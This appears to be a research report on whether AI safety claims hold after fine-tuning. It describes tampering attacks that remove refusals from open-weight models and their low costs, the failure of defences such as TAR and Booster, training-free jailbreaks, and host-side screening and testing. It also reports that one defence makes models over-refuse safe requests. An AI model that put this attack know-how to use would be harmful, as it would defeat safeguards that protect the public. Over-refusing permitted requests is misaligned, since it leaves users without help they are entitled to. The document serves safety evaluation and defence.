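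The scores also depend on which model grades the answers. Most of the published figures come from a general-purpose OpenAI model following a scoring guide. When the researchers instead used a smaller model trained for grading, the average for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after malicious tampering fell from 0.85 to 0.76. The models ranked much the same, but a developer promising to stay below a particular score would have to name the grader.

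### Do added defences help?

Hossain and colleagues also tested seven published defences that developers can build into a model before release. They applied each defence to three models, using the settings its inventors recommended, then repeated the full set of attacks on all 21 resulting models.

None of the seven defences withstood the attacks while keeping the model useful. Four changed the average harm score by no more than 0.04 on two of the models. Two others left the Llama models nearly useless, with MMLU-Pro scores of 7 to 9 percent, yet these models still scored at least 0.70 for harm. The seventh, TAR, lowered the average harm score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

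Several of these defences were designed for weaker attackers, so the researchers also tried a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps on data that was only 2 percent harmful. They adjusted two of the defences to resist this attack and then searched again for settings that would defeat them. With these adjustments, the harm score of Qwen3-8B protected by a defence called Booster fell from 0.56 to 0.07. For Llama-3-8B with the same defence, it fell only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against the full-strength attack, every combination of model and defence scored at least 0.82.

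For Booster on Qwen3-8B, this gives two points on the curve, 0.07 at the small budget and at least 0.82 at the large one. A developer could make the defence look excellent by publishing only the small-budget result, or hide a real benefit for careless users by publishing only the large-budget one. It would help to know where between the two budgets the defence fails, but Hossain and colleagues did not map that range.

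Their tests cover only safeguards that make a model refuse. They did not test models whose developers kept dangerous knowledge out by filtering the training data, such as those in *Deep Ignorance*.

### How thousands of steps became a few hundred

In 2024, a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) seemed to show that a developer could make safeguards last. Tamirisa and colleagues first trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to scramble its processing of a forbidden subject, such as knowledge useful for biological weapons. They then simulated many fine-tuning attacks of 64 steps each and adjusted the weights so that, after the same kind of attack, the model would still do no better than guessing on that subject.

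They reported that the safeguard resisted attacks of up to 5,000 steps, in tests against as many as 28 attackers with different settings. After the attacks, the protected model correctly answered 35.2 percent of a set of biosecurity questions on average. The original model scored 70.5 percent, and guessing would give 25 percent.

Qi and colleagues then retested TAR and an earlier defence called RepNoise, using mostly the kinds of attack that the inventors said these defences could resist. The table shows why the first evaluations were too favourable.

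| Weakness in the first evaluation | What Qi and colleagues did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RepNoise's test code removed all randomness | Ran the same attacks five times with the data in different orders | In two of the settings, the worst run was about as harmful as an undefended model |
| TAR's reported results missed the most successful runs | Ran three of the original attacks five times each | The best run of every attack scored above 60 percent on the biosecurity questions |
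| The inventors wrote their own training software | Used a popular public program | Attacks succeeded more consistently |
| The tests covered few combinations of settings | Made small changes to one attack | An attack that had sometimes failed became reliable |
| The questions came in one format | Put them in Llama 3's usual chat format | The first version of TAR scored above 45 percent, up from about 25 |
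| The usefulness tests were narrow | Tried seven common tests | On school maths, the second version of TAR scored 4.8 percent, down from the original model's 74.4 |

Randomness matters because an attacker can try again. If an attack works one time in five, someone who tries it five times has a 67 percent chance of at least one success. At the price worked out above, five attempts of 1,000 steps each would cost about $16.

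TAR's inventors released the second version after finding that some biology had got into the data meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities. The new version no longer had the first one's weakness in the chat format, but it often produced nonsense when asked harmless questions, such as what microbiology is. It also complied with harmful requests on other subjects more often than the original model did. A developer who used it would have lost much of the model's value and some of its other safeguards, and the protection still failed.

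Reporting an average also made TAR look stronger than it was. An attacker needs only one method that works, so the curve uses the highest score. Tamirisa and colleagues' results showed that TAR was much weaker against adapters, but they did not emphasise this in their main claim. They released their models and code, which made the retest possible.

Casper and colleagues generalise from cases like this one, writing that researchers who invent defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while outside testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred steps. Part of that gap may come from the different units. At 64 examples per step, 10,000 examples amount to about 156 steps, so a defence that survived them would be consistent with the outside testers' results. But TAR's claim was in steps, so the difference in units doesn't explain the gap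 in its case.

The number of training steps a defence withstands can also be irrelevant. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* reports that two simple methods that involve no training raised the success rate of attacks on models with defences built to survive fine-tuning from less than 10 percent to between 16 and 97 percent. A developer could truthfully promise that a model resists 5,000 training steps even though its safeguards can be bypassed without any training.

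### Releases that keep part of the model protected

Some researchers would release most of a model's weights and protect a small part from change. In *Gradient Immunity*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) add a component after the model's last layer. The model still answers normally, but when someone trains it on a harmful example, the component is meant to block the gradient from travelling back through the model, so that the model doesn't learn from the example.

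The component works on h, the row of numbers that represents a piece of text inside the model. It uses a fixed matrix W and produces:

O(h) = (h W hᵀ) h

Here hᵀ is h written as a column, so the part in brackets is a single number and O(h) is a rescaled copy of h. Every term in the gradient contains hW or hWᵀ. Huang and colleagues choose W so that both are zero for a collection of harmful examples, which makes the gradient zero.

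Suppose harmful texts appear as pairs like (3, 0), harmless ones as pairs like (3, 2), and W has rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). For the harmless text, hW is (0, 2), the number in brackets is 4, and the output is (12, 8). A second component, the inverse adapter, scales this back to (3, 2), so the model's answer doesn't change. For the harmful text, hW is (0, 0), so no gradient gets through. The output is also zero, so the inverse adapter couldn't recover the original pair. In practice, Huang and colleagues work with values close to zero and block the gradient whenever a measure of closeness passes a threshold.

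In six combinations of models and datasets, the rate of harmful answers after malicious fine-tuning stayed close to its level before release. On one of the harder datasets, stronger protection also blocked more of the legitimate training.

These results depend on what the attacker is allowed to do. Huang and colleagues exclude anyone who deletes, bypasses, replaces or separately retrains the protected component, because they expect such attacks to cost much more than ordinary fine-tuning. They also assume a small budget, such as one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory and about 100 harmful examples. They suggest protecting the component by encrypting it or entangling it with the rest of the model, but did not test whether that would stop an attacker. The experiments therefore show that the component blocks learning while it is in place, but not how much removing it would cost.

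Other designs withhold part of the model from users. A developer could run some layers on its own servers, but Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions of small models, and nobody knows how the difficulty grows with size. Sending data between the user and the servers also slows the model down. Locking a model to secure hardware would exclude the many users who can't get that hardware. Encryption that lets a model run without revealing its weights currently works only for models with tens of millions of weights, roughly a hundredth the size of the Llama model that the Seoul hospital used.

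The clinic would lose some of what it wanted from an open model under the first of these designs, because it would depend on the developer's servers and have to send them data derived from its notes. Casper and colleagues see such designs mainly as steps toward a full release.

### Who has which budget?

A cost of $130 is hard to interpret without knowing who might pay it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* describes possible attackers by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the dangerous subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. Each has four or five levels. Money ranges from under $1,000 to $10 million or more, and time from under a day to six months or more. The table uses three of these attributes to describe four example attackers. The first three attackers are hypothetical, and the fourth is the one OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss.

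| Attacker | Technical skill | Money | Time | What the budget allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person who downloads a stripped model | Can run a model on their own machine | Under $1,000 | Under a day | No changes to the weights, but full use of somebody else's |
| Skilled individual | Can change weights directly | Under $1,000 | Up to a week | About 300 of the 1,000-step runs priced above |
| Small funded team | Can change weights directly | $50,000 to $1 million | One to six months | A wide search, plus specialised data |
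| OpenAI's imagined attacker | Can change weights directly | $1 million to $10 million | Not stated | Extensive further training with strong software |

The taxonomy places people who can change weights at its second-highest skill level, "expert". By the conversion above, changing weights to remove refusals takes only the lowest levels of money and time. Skill would then be the main obstacle, but a weak one, since hospitals already train adapters for ordinary work.

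Developers rarely say which of these people they have in mind. James Zhang, who wrote the taxonomy, compared the safety policies of twelve companies. Magic's policy has the clearest description, a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computation. Others refer only to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors, and some describe no attacker. Major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, mostly haven't published such descriptions, although they can do the least about an attacker after release.

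### A promise a developer could defend

Qi and colleagues suggest that developers learn from safe makers. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood 15 minutes of attack by an expert using a limited set of common burglary tools. The rating doesn't mean that nobody can open the safe, and a buyer who expects a better-equipped burglar can buy a stronger safe.

A developer whose results were about as good as those for Booster on Qwen3-8B could say something similar:

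"By 1 December 2026, we had fine-tuned this model with adapters for up to 64 steps, at 64 examples per step, on data that was at most 2 percent harmful. We tried 40 combinations of settings and ran each five times. No version that kept 90 percent of the model's MMLU-Pro score had a StrongREJECT score above 0.10 with the grader we name. We did not test merging, direct editing or methods that need no training. We expect a skilled person could remove the refusals for less than $200."

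At the rates used above, each 64-step run would cost about 21 cents, so this promise offers no protection from a determined attacker. It could still be useful to the clinic. Training on 1,000 notes, 64 at a time, would take about 16 steps per pass, so the clinic could make four passes within the limit. With eight notes at a time, a single pass would take 125 steps and exceed the limit. The clinic would therefore have to follow the stated number of examples per step as well as the number of steps, and would still need its own refusal test.

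To promise more, a developer would need to do much more testing. Suppose 40 attempts to remove a safeguard all fail. The true chance of success could still be 7 percent per attempt, and an attacker who made 40 more attempts would then have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. To be 95 percent confident that such an attacker had at most a 5 percent chance, the developer would need about 2,300 failures in a row. At $3.30 per attempt, that would cost around $7,700, which any company that trains large models could afford. But this calculation holds only if all attempts are alike and independent, and real attackers learn from their failures and invent new methods.

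The testers should therefore include outsiders who didn't build the safeguard and can choose their own methods, including some that need no training. They should raise the budget until the safeguard breaks and publish the budget that broke it, because a safeguard that has never failed may only have been tested against weak attacks. They should also check a wide range of ordinary uses and test models as large as the one the developer plans to release.

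Finally, the developer should be able to explain why the safeguard works. Qi and colleagues found that some attacks on TAR had failed because the attackers' training became unstable in its first few steps. Different settings avoided the instability, so the protection had come from a flaw in those particular attacks. Evidence that the model had never learned the dangerous material would be a much better reason to expect the next attack to fail.

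## Can a company that hosts fine-tuning keep its safety claims valid?

Anyone who has downloaded a model can try to remove its safeguards in private. With hosted fine-tuning, every attempt runs on the company's machines, so the company can vet customers, screen their data, control the training, test the tuned model before anyone uses it, monitor its use and withdraw it. If the clinic accepted some loss of privacy and had a host train its adapter, it would face most of these checks.

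### What hosts check

Some hosts vet customers for the more powerful kinds of fine-tuning. In May, Microsoft (2026) moved reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5, in which the model learns from grades on its answers, out of preview but limited it to customers it approves. The announcement doesn't say what applicants must show. Vetting may keep out people who mean harm, but it can't prevent an honest customer, such as a children's clinic that would probably get approval, from causing harm by accident.

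The host can then check the training data. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written for the GPT-4 family of models, describes software that checks a customer's examples for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If it finds anything above a set severity, the training job fails. The clinic's notes might fail this check, since some could describe how a child was hurt.

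In a post on Microsoft's support forum, *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025) asked for help with a similar problem. The screen on training data had rejected violent examples that a classifier needed to learn from. Ayala's organisation already had permission to change the content filters on finished models, but the training-data screen still applied.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, also has alerts for jailbreak prompts and sensitive information in training files, according to its *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation for generative AI model customization*. An alert for sensitive information could catch a patient's name that the clinic had failed to redact.

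The host can test the fine-tuned model before releasing it to the customer. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a test in 13 categories, including illicit advice, hate and instructions for self-harm. If too many answers fail in any category, OpenAI blocks the model. Microsoft simulates conversations with the finished model and blocks it if harmful answers exceed a threshold that customers can't change.

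These tests provide little evidence about how a model handles the most dangerous requests. Microsoft's four categories don't include weapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI's closest category is illicit advice, and its example is a request about how to shoplift. Both companies also tell customers which categories a model failed, so customers can fix the data and try again. This helps honest customers, but repeated attempts give an unsafe model more chances to pass by luck.

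Microsoft keeps only the verdict, deployable or not deployable. That protects the customer's privacy, but the clinic wouldn't get a refusal rate for its safety argument or learn whether the latest version was worse than the one before. OpenAI advises customers to run their own evaluations for their uses. It had scheduled its hosted evaluation tool to close on 30 November 2026, and it directs users to another tool, Promptfoo.

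Once the clinic's version is running, the host can screen what goes in and out. Microsoft puts default content filters on all its hosted OpenAI models except Whisper, which transcribes speech. AWS runs classifiers on requests and answers to look for abuse, without any employee reading the text. It may include models that customers have fine-tuned in these checks.

Customers can also add their own filters. AWS advertises some that block up to 88 percent of harmful content, which means at least 12 percent gets through. If fine-tuning had raised the clinic's rate of dangerous answers from 1 to 10 percent, at least 1.2 percent of dangerous requests would still get a harmful answer, ten times as many as with the base model behind the same filter.

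### Withdrawal and the end of OpenAI's service

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning. It stopped accepting organisations new to fine-tuning on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July it cut off those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can't start new training after 6 January 2027. Fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base models. It will retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027.

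The notice doesn't give safety as a reason. A blog post by Tessl, a software company, links the closure to better base models that need less fine-tuning.

Microsoft is keeping its versions of the same models available longer. In February 2026, a Microsoft employee announced that customers' fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o would run until 31 March 2027 (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). By mid-2026, Microsoft had moved the date to 1 October 2027. It scheduled the GPT-4.1 base model for retirement in October 2026 but lets customers run their fine-tuned versions for another year.

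A derivative can thus outlive its base model on the host's machines. This is convenient for customers, but someone has to keep the safety evidence current. If researchers discover a new weakness in GPT-4.1 next summer, Microsoft will need to test customers' versions for it, even though the base model will no longer be on sale. Keeping a copy of the base model for comparison would help.

### Treating lost refusals as forgetting

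A host also controls how training is done, which may be its most useful advantage. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treat the loss of refusals as catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old skill while learning a new one. They tested six methods from continual learning, the field that tries to prevent such forgetting, with the customer supplying the data and the host running the training.

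The best overall was dark experience replay, or DER. The host first stores a few hundred dangerous requests, together with the scores that the safe model gives to each possible next token. During training, it minimises:

loss = error on the customer's data + λ × average of (new scores − stored scores)²

The number λ sets how much the stored scores matter. Suppose the safe model gives "I", as in "I can't help", a score of 9 and "Sure" a score of 4. If training on the clinic's notes moves these scores to 7 and 6, the model still starts with "I", so a test that counts refusals would show no change. But the penalty is already (7 − 9)² + (6 − 4)² = 8, so training pushes the scores back toward their stored values before the model stops refusing.

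Alssum and colleagues first taught Llama-2-7B to refuse, using 10,000 examples. Half were harmful requests with refusals, and half were harmless requests that looked dangerous. They then trained adapters on 5,000 school maths problems. DER and the other replay methods reused 250 safety examples during this training. Learning without forgetting, the second method in the table, needs no stored examples. It keeps the model's final internal states close to those of the safe model.

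| Result | Ordinary fine-tuning | DER | Learning without forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered, harmless data | 66.0% | 0.5% | 2.7% |
| Maths problems solved, harmless data | 24.8% | 22.0% | 20.4% |
| Harmful requests answered, 10% harmful data | 76.7% | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| Safe requests refused, 10% harmful data | 1.3% | 14.4% | 3.0% |

A model fine-tuned using learning without forgetting refused few safe requests, but it answered 55.6 percent of harmful requests when 20 percent of the training data was harmful. With DER, the model answered only 4.8 percent, even when 30 percent of the data was harmful. A third method discourages changes to the individual weights that seem to matter most for refusals. With this method, the model answered 44.8 percent of harmful requests after training on harmless maths problems.

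DER's protection makes the model less useful. The model solved about a ninth fewer maths problems than after ordinary fine-tuning. It also refused one in seven safe requests that sounded dangerous, so it might turn away a therapist who asks about a child's burns. The extra data DER needs is a smaller drawback, since cutting the stored examples from 250 to 50 raised the share of harmful answers only from 2.3 to 3.5 percent.

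These were small, older models that the researchers had trained to refuse in one short round. A commercial model's refusals might be easier or harder to preserve. The harmful data was also undisguised, so ordinary screening could have caught much of it.

### Scoring each training example

Content filters screen for harmful subjects, so they miss examples whose content is harmless but which weaken refusals. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure the direction in which each example would move the model's weights. They first train one copy of a model on harmful answers and give another copy extra safety training. The weight changes in the first copy define a danger direction, and those in the second define a safety direction.

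In one experiment, fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless instructions moved its weights steadily in the danger direction and hardly at all in the safety direction. An automated safety score fell only from 5 to 4 while the drift toward danger grew from 0 to 6, then dropped below 1 as the drift slowed.

To score an example, the researchers calculate the change that a single training step on it would make to the weights. Let u be that change, d the danger direction and s the safety direction, all scaled to length 1:

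risk score = u·d − u·s

They add up this score over all the matrices that the adapter changes. In a model with two weights, let d be (1, 0) and s be (0, 1). An example that moves the weights by (0.6, −0.8) scores 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. An example that moves them by (0.6, 0.8) goes equally far towards danger but also goes towards safety, so it scores 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2.

Wang and colleagues ranked harmless examples by this score and took 1,000 from each of five levels of risk. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each group. The resulting models answered 71.3, 29.5, 10.2, 7.3 and 2.6 percent of harmful requests, in order from the riskiest group to the safest. Harmful answers fell at every step in 10 of 12 tests across three models and two datasets.

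A host could save money by calculating the scores on a small model. Scores from Qwen3-8B also sorted the data correctly for Qwen3-32B, whose rate of harmful answers ranged from 28.9 percent after training on the riskiest group to 2.0 percent after training on the safest. But when the researchers used the Qwen scores to choose data for Llama-3.1-8B, even the safest group produced a model that answered 28 percent of harmful requests. A host can therefore use the scores to rank examples, but not to establish that a dataset is safe.

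The clinic might also need some of the worst-scoring notes. If those notes were mostly about injuries, removing them could leave the model bad at writing about injuries. The main experiments measured safety, not usefulness. Wang and colleagues warn that someone could use the same scores to pick the most damaging data, so a host has good reason not to show customers the scores.

### Why the finished model matters most

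*Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, showed that screening training examples one at a time has basic limits. Screening is still worth doing because it removes openly harmful data with little effort, but a host can't base its safety argument on having approved every example. It has to rely more on tests of the finished model and on what happens when people use it.

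Tests alone aren't enough either. If the clinic's version gave a harmful answer to one ordinary request in 10,000, a test with 2,000 such requests would miss the problem 82 percent of the time. Ten therapists who each sent 20 requests a day would get a harmful answer about once every 50 working days. Monitoring could alert the host if its software recognised the answer as harmful. But a classifier trained to find violence or hate could easily overlook bad advice about a child's exercises, so the therapists' reports would still matter.

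Monitoring also reduces the privacy that the clinic wanted. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon's AI service keeps requests and answers for some models for up to 30 days so that software can check them for abuse. Some business customers are exempt until the end of 2026. AWS doesn't share the stored text with the outside developers whose models it hosts. This is better for patients, but a developer may not see the evidence that its safety claim has failed in a customer's version. AWS would have to report the problem to the developer without passing on the conversation.

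### Who answers for the result

Alssum and colleagues assume that hosts are responsible for what customers' models produce, but the hosts' own documents commit them to less. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use*, which cover its fine-tuning platform Tinker, give the company "the right (but not the obligation) to monitor" what customers do. The customer must make sure that its own users follow the rules. The company's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* also applies to modified versions of its weights, so the clinic would still be bound by the policy after training.

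AWS treats a custom model as the customer's content, according to ConductAtlas' record of the company's terms, *Amazon Bedrock Custom Model and Fine-Tuning Data Terms*. AWS's *Security, Guardrails, and Observability in Amazon Bedrock* calls security "a shared responsibility between AWS and you", but this covers the security of cloud systems, not who must show that a fine-tuned model refuses dangerous requests.

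A host's right to monitor is weak support for a safety case, because the host can stop using it. A host that cites monitoring as evidence should commit to doing it, and say what it looks for and how quickly it acts.

### What a host can promise

A host can honestly extend some claims to the clinic's version, but each one requires work or restricts the customer.

| Claim | Can the host make it for the clinic's version? | Cost |
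|---|---|---|
| A filter screens every request and answer | Yes, if the clinic can't turn it off | Some blocked notes, and a check that the filter can read the clinic's shorthand |
| The version refuses at least 98 percent of dangerous requests | Only if that version has passed a suitable test | A new test after every round of training |
| No version trained on the service exceeds a stated capability ceiling | Yes, if the host's worst-case tests cover all the training and data it allows | Expensive tests in advance, and limits on what customers can train |
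| The host will stop serving a version it finds dangerous | Yes, while it keeps the weights | Monitoring, and the risk that the clinic suddenly loses a tool it depends on |
| The version gives sound clinical advice | No, unless the host tests for it with specialists | Work that the clinic is better placed to do |

The refusal test need not be expensive. Generating 2,000 answers that average 500 tokens each would cost $10, at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. If grading cost the same, testing each version would cost about $20, or $200,000 for 10,000 customers' versions. Writing good test requests and investigating failures would cost extra.

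Errors also add up at that scale. Under the pass mark in the clinic's illustrative contract, a version that refuses 99 percent fails about one time in fifty. If all 10,000 versions were that good, the host would wrongly block about 200. If 1,000 of them instead refused only 98 percent, about 40 of those would pass. The host can therefore state how reliable its test is, but it can't promise that every passing version is safe.

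The host loses its other controls if the base model is open-weight and the clinic downloads its adapter. The clinic could still cite the test result for that exact version, but it would have to maintain the other protections itself.

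## How the checking is divided, and whether modifiers can do it

When the clinic downloads its adapter from a host, it takes over work that the host used to do. Cloud companies have long divided such work using a shared-responsibility model, a table showing which party must do each task. Several organisations have now written similar tables for AI, which generally assign fine-tuning to someone but are much less clear about who should repeat the developer's safety tests afterwards. Those tests also take more prompts and more repetition than a small organisation might expect.

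### Tables of tasks and parties

An organisation that runs its own computers is responsible for all of their security. When it moves to the cloud, the provider takes over some of that work. Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* explains that the amount depends on the type of service. A customer keeps most of the work when renting bare machines and little when renting finished software.

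Microsoft's version for AI has three layers: the platform, which includes the model, the application built on it, and the way people use it. A customer that brings its own model to rented machines manages that model's security. On the managed service Azure AI, Microsoft and the customer share responsibility for model design, tuning and integration, so the clinic can't tell from this division who should test the refusals after tuning. Microsoft also advises that only organisations with deep expertise in data science and in AI security, privacy and ethics should build custom models. If fine-tuning counts as building a custom model, few clinics should attempt it.

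The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is a project of the standards body OASIS Open. Its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) is more specific. In tables of this kind, the accountable party answers for the result and the responsible party does the work. These are five of the framework's rows, without its column for companies that provide software for AI agents.

| Task | Model provider | Cloud platform | Application developer | Organisation using the application |
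|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and customisation | Accountable | Supports | Responsible | Supports |
| Model safety and security | Accountable | Supports | Supports | Not involved |
| Model accountability and audit | Accountable | Supports | Responsible | Supports |
| Content filtering | Accountable | Supports | Supports | Responsible |
| Application safety | Supports | Supports | Accountable | Responsible |

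CoSAI wants exactly one accountable party for each task. For fine-tuning, that party is the model provider, but CoSAI uses this term both for companies that train models from scratch and for those that tune models for a particular field. If the clinic trains an adapter through a hosted service, the accountable party could therefore be the original developer or the clinic. CoSAI expects application developers to use models unchanged or customise them lightly, for instance by writing better prompts, so the clinic isn't a typical application developer.

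The division is clearer when an organisation runs an open model on rented machines. In that case, CoSAI gives the customer "complete responsibility for model safety and security", including filters and monitoring. But a summary table in the same document marks the model layer for this case as both customer-owned and provider-managed.

None of CoSAI's tables includes the task of repeating the original safety tests on a changed model. Model providers must publish weaknesses they discover, but no row requires a modifier to find out whether a new weakness affects its version. CoSAI's example of the minimum evidence a model provider should supply includes a model card, documents about the training data, and the results of attempts to make the model misbehave, but not the test prompts, which the clinic would need to rerun the tests. CoSAI leaves penalties to laws and contracts.

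The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, assigns roles partly by what an organisation distributes. Its *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) defines a model provider as a party that develops, trains and distributes a foundational or fine-tuned model. If the clinic published its version, it would therefore come under the same guidance as the company that trained the base model. That guidance, the Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), covers 18 domains, from auditing to managing staff devices, which is a lot for a children's clinic with one adapter to follow.

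If the clinic kept its version private, it would look more like an AI customer. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* tells customers to read the provider's independent assessments and raise any gaps. But those assessments would describe the base model, not the clinic's version. Bregkou's *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (2026) reports that the latest edition has 247 controls, 13 of them on model security. Her examples of the threats they address, such as poisoned models and unauthorised access, are mostly attacks, whereas the clinic is mainly worried about an accident.

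ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, includes controls on dealings with suppliers and customers. According to Bregkou, it sets requirements and high-level objectives, and more detailed controls are needed to put them into practice. CoSAI offers its own tables as a way to meet the standard's clause on roles. An organisation could therefore follow the standard and still have to work out who repeats the refusal test.

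The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and research groups, recognises the clinic's position more directly. Its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) treats "model adapters", the people who fine-tune open models, as a separate group. The non-profit argues that several parties should share the work of reducing risk because open models are developed in a decentralised way. Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang (2024) had taken the same approach in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, after a workshop with GitHub, the software-sharing site. According to GitHub's *Advancing responsible practices for open source AI* (2024), their advice is for anyone who builds, hosts, adapts or serves these models. Treating adapters as a separate group avoids the confusion in CoSAI's table, but the guidance is voluntary.

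### Licences and use policies

Someone who downloads an open model often has no agreement with its developer beyond the licence and any attached use policy. Meta's licence prohibits military use, for example, and Thinking Machines applies its acceptable use policy to modified versions of its weights. These rules limit what people do with a model, so the clinic could obey a ban on military use without ever checking whether its version still refuses dangerous requests.

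Developers of open models also have little power to enforce these rules. *PRISM* (2024) found that use policies for open models are often less restrictive than those for closed models, probably because they are hard to enforce after release. It proposes separate software that checks requests and answers against a policy, whatever model is running. Users could leave this software out, as they could any filter on a downloaded model.

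Hosts can enforce their policies, but they sometimes mistake safety testing for a violation. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested the safety of fine-tuned copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. During the tests, OpenAI warned them that it had flagged their account for generating political campaign material, almost certainly because of ten prompts in the safety test. They couldn't resolve the problem before their deadline, so they dropped those prompts and continued. A clinic that sent 2,000 dangerous requests to its own hosted model could be flagged too. Hosts that expect customers to test their models should let customers register tests in advance.

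### How many prompts a refusal test needs

Suppose the clinic sends its model 300 dangerous requests and the model refuses them all. The true failure rate might still be above zero. If the model answers a share p of such requests, the chance that it refuses all n requests in a test is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that the test can't rule out at 95 percent confidence:

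(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If the model refuses all 300 requests, the clinic can say only that it probably answers fewer than one dangerous request in a hundred. To show a rate below 0.1 percent, the clinic would need about 3,000 refusals in a row. If the model answers even one request, showing a rate below 1 percent would take 473 requests instead of 300.

Testing each subject separately takes many more requests. Fraser and colleagues used SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 dangerous or inappropriate requests, ten in each of 44 categories. A model that refused all 440 would probably have an overall failure rate below 0.7 percent. But refusing all ten requests in one category is consistent with a failure rate of up to 26 percent there. Since fine-tuning can weaken refusals in some subjects more than others, the clinic could miss a serious problem in one subject. Showing a rate below 1 percent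 in every category would take 13,200 requests.

The formula also assumes that the requests are independent and resemble those the model will receive. Three hundred rewordings of thirty questions give less evidence than three hundred different questions, and testing only in English can't show how a model responds in French, however many requests are used.

Automated grading adds its own errors. If a grader misclassifies one refusal in 200 as a harmful answer, a perfect model will seem to fail about 15 times in 3,000. Staff can correct these errors by reading the apparent failures. They would also have to read a sample of the apparent refusals to find harmful answers that the grader wrongly passed.

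### Results that change from run to run

Fraser and colleagues at the National Research Council Canada, working on behalf of the Canadian AI Safety Institute, measured how much safety results vary with factors that most people would ignore. They trained adapters for Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on 14,624 everyday instructions from either Dolly or Alpaca. They ran each training setup five times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made during training, and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. Together with a further experiment on Llama, this produced 150 saved versions, or checkpoints.

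In the most extreme case, Llama models trained on Dolly for four passes answered between 73 and 82 percent of the 440 harmful requests, depending on the random seed. Models trained on the same data with the same settings therefore differed by up to about 40 requests.

Some of that difference came from temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At zero, the model normally picks the most likely token. The figures of 73 and 82 percent come from tests at a temperature of 0.7. The fine-tuned Llama models answered more harmful requests on average at 0.7 than at zero, but the results overlapped enough that someone who trained only one model might have concluded the opposite. Temperature made no clear difference for Mistral.

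Repeating the test on the same model also changed the score, generally by more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. One fine-tuned Llama model rebuked the user for a racist request in one answer and wrote racist abuse in another, so a user who is refused may get the content by asking again.

The levels of harm in this study may not apply to the clinic. The paper calls both models instruction-tuned, but the files it links to appear to be the versions from before instruction tuning, which would have had few refusals to lose. The variation between runs is still a good reason to distrust a single result.

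In the further experiment, the researchers trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions, and it ended up much less harmful than when they used the answers that came with the two datasets. This suggests that new content does more damage than the training process itself. The clinic's notes would be new to its model, so the clinic can't count on the milder result.

Even if the clinic retrains on the same notes, it gets a different version and has to test that one too. A developer that makes a promise about a class of adapters should base it on tests of several seeds. Fraser and colleagues also recommend testing every generation setting that users can change, and measuring how harmful the answers are as well as how often the model complies.

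Repeating the training doesn't have to cost much. One run on GPT-4o-mini cost $17.42 with the Alpaca data and $37.95 with Dolly, so five runs would cost between $87 and $190. These hosted models became less harmful after fine-tuning, which the researchers attribute to safeguards OpenAI had added. The researchers couldn't see what those safeguards were, so a customer would learn that its model had passed but not why.

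### How safe published derivatives are

In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) examined models that other people had fine-tuned and published. They found 2,688 derivatives of four popular base models with 1 to 2 billion weights on Hugging Face. They kept the 1,298 whose model cards contained words related to fine-tuning or safety, then used a language model to check what each card documented.

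Only 147 cards described any safety aims or measures, about 11 percent of those checked and 5 percent of all the derivatives. Some of these offered little reassurance, because a card could count as documenting safety by saying that its maker had removed the model's refusals. More cards, 1,067, stated the task the model was trained for, but only 65 documented the task, method, data and safety together.

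Han and Takahashi then hand-picked a varied group of well-documented models, 12 small derivatives and 8 larger ones, and tested them on 15 public sets of prompts. The table shows the average results, including those after a repair the researchers designed. A higher safety score means fewer harmful answers. Acceptance is the percentage of harmless requests that the models answered. Many of the harmless requests were worded to look dangerous.

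| Base model (derivatives tested) | Safety: base | Safety: derivatives | Safety: after repair | Acceptance: base | Acceptance: derivatives | Acceptance: after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (8) | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.3 | 27.4 | 30.0 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (4) | 64.0 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 46.4 | 26.3 | 24.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (4) | 64.6 | 66.0 | 67.2 | 35.1 | 31.3 | 26.9 |
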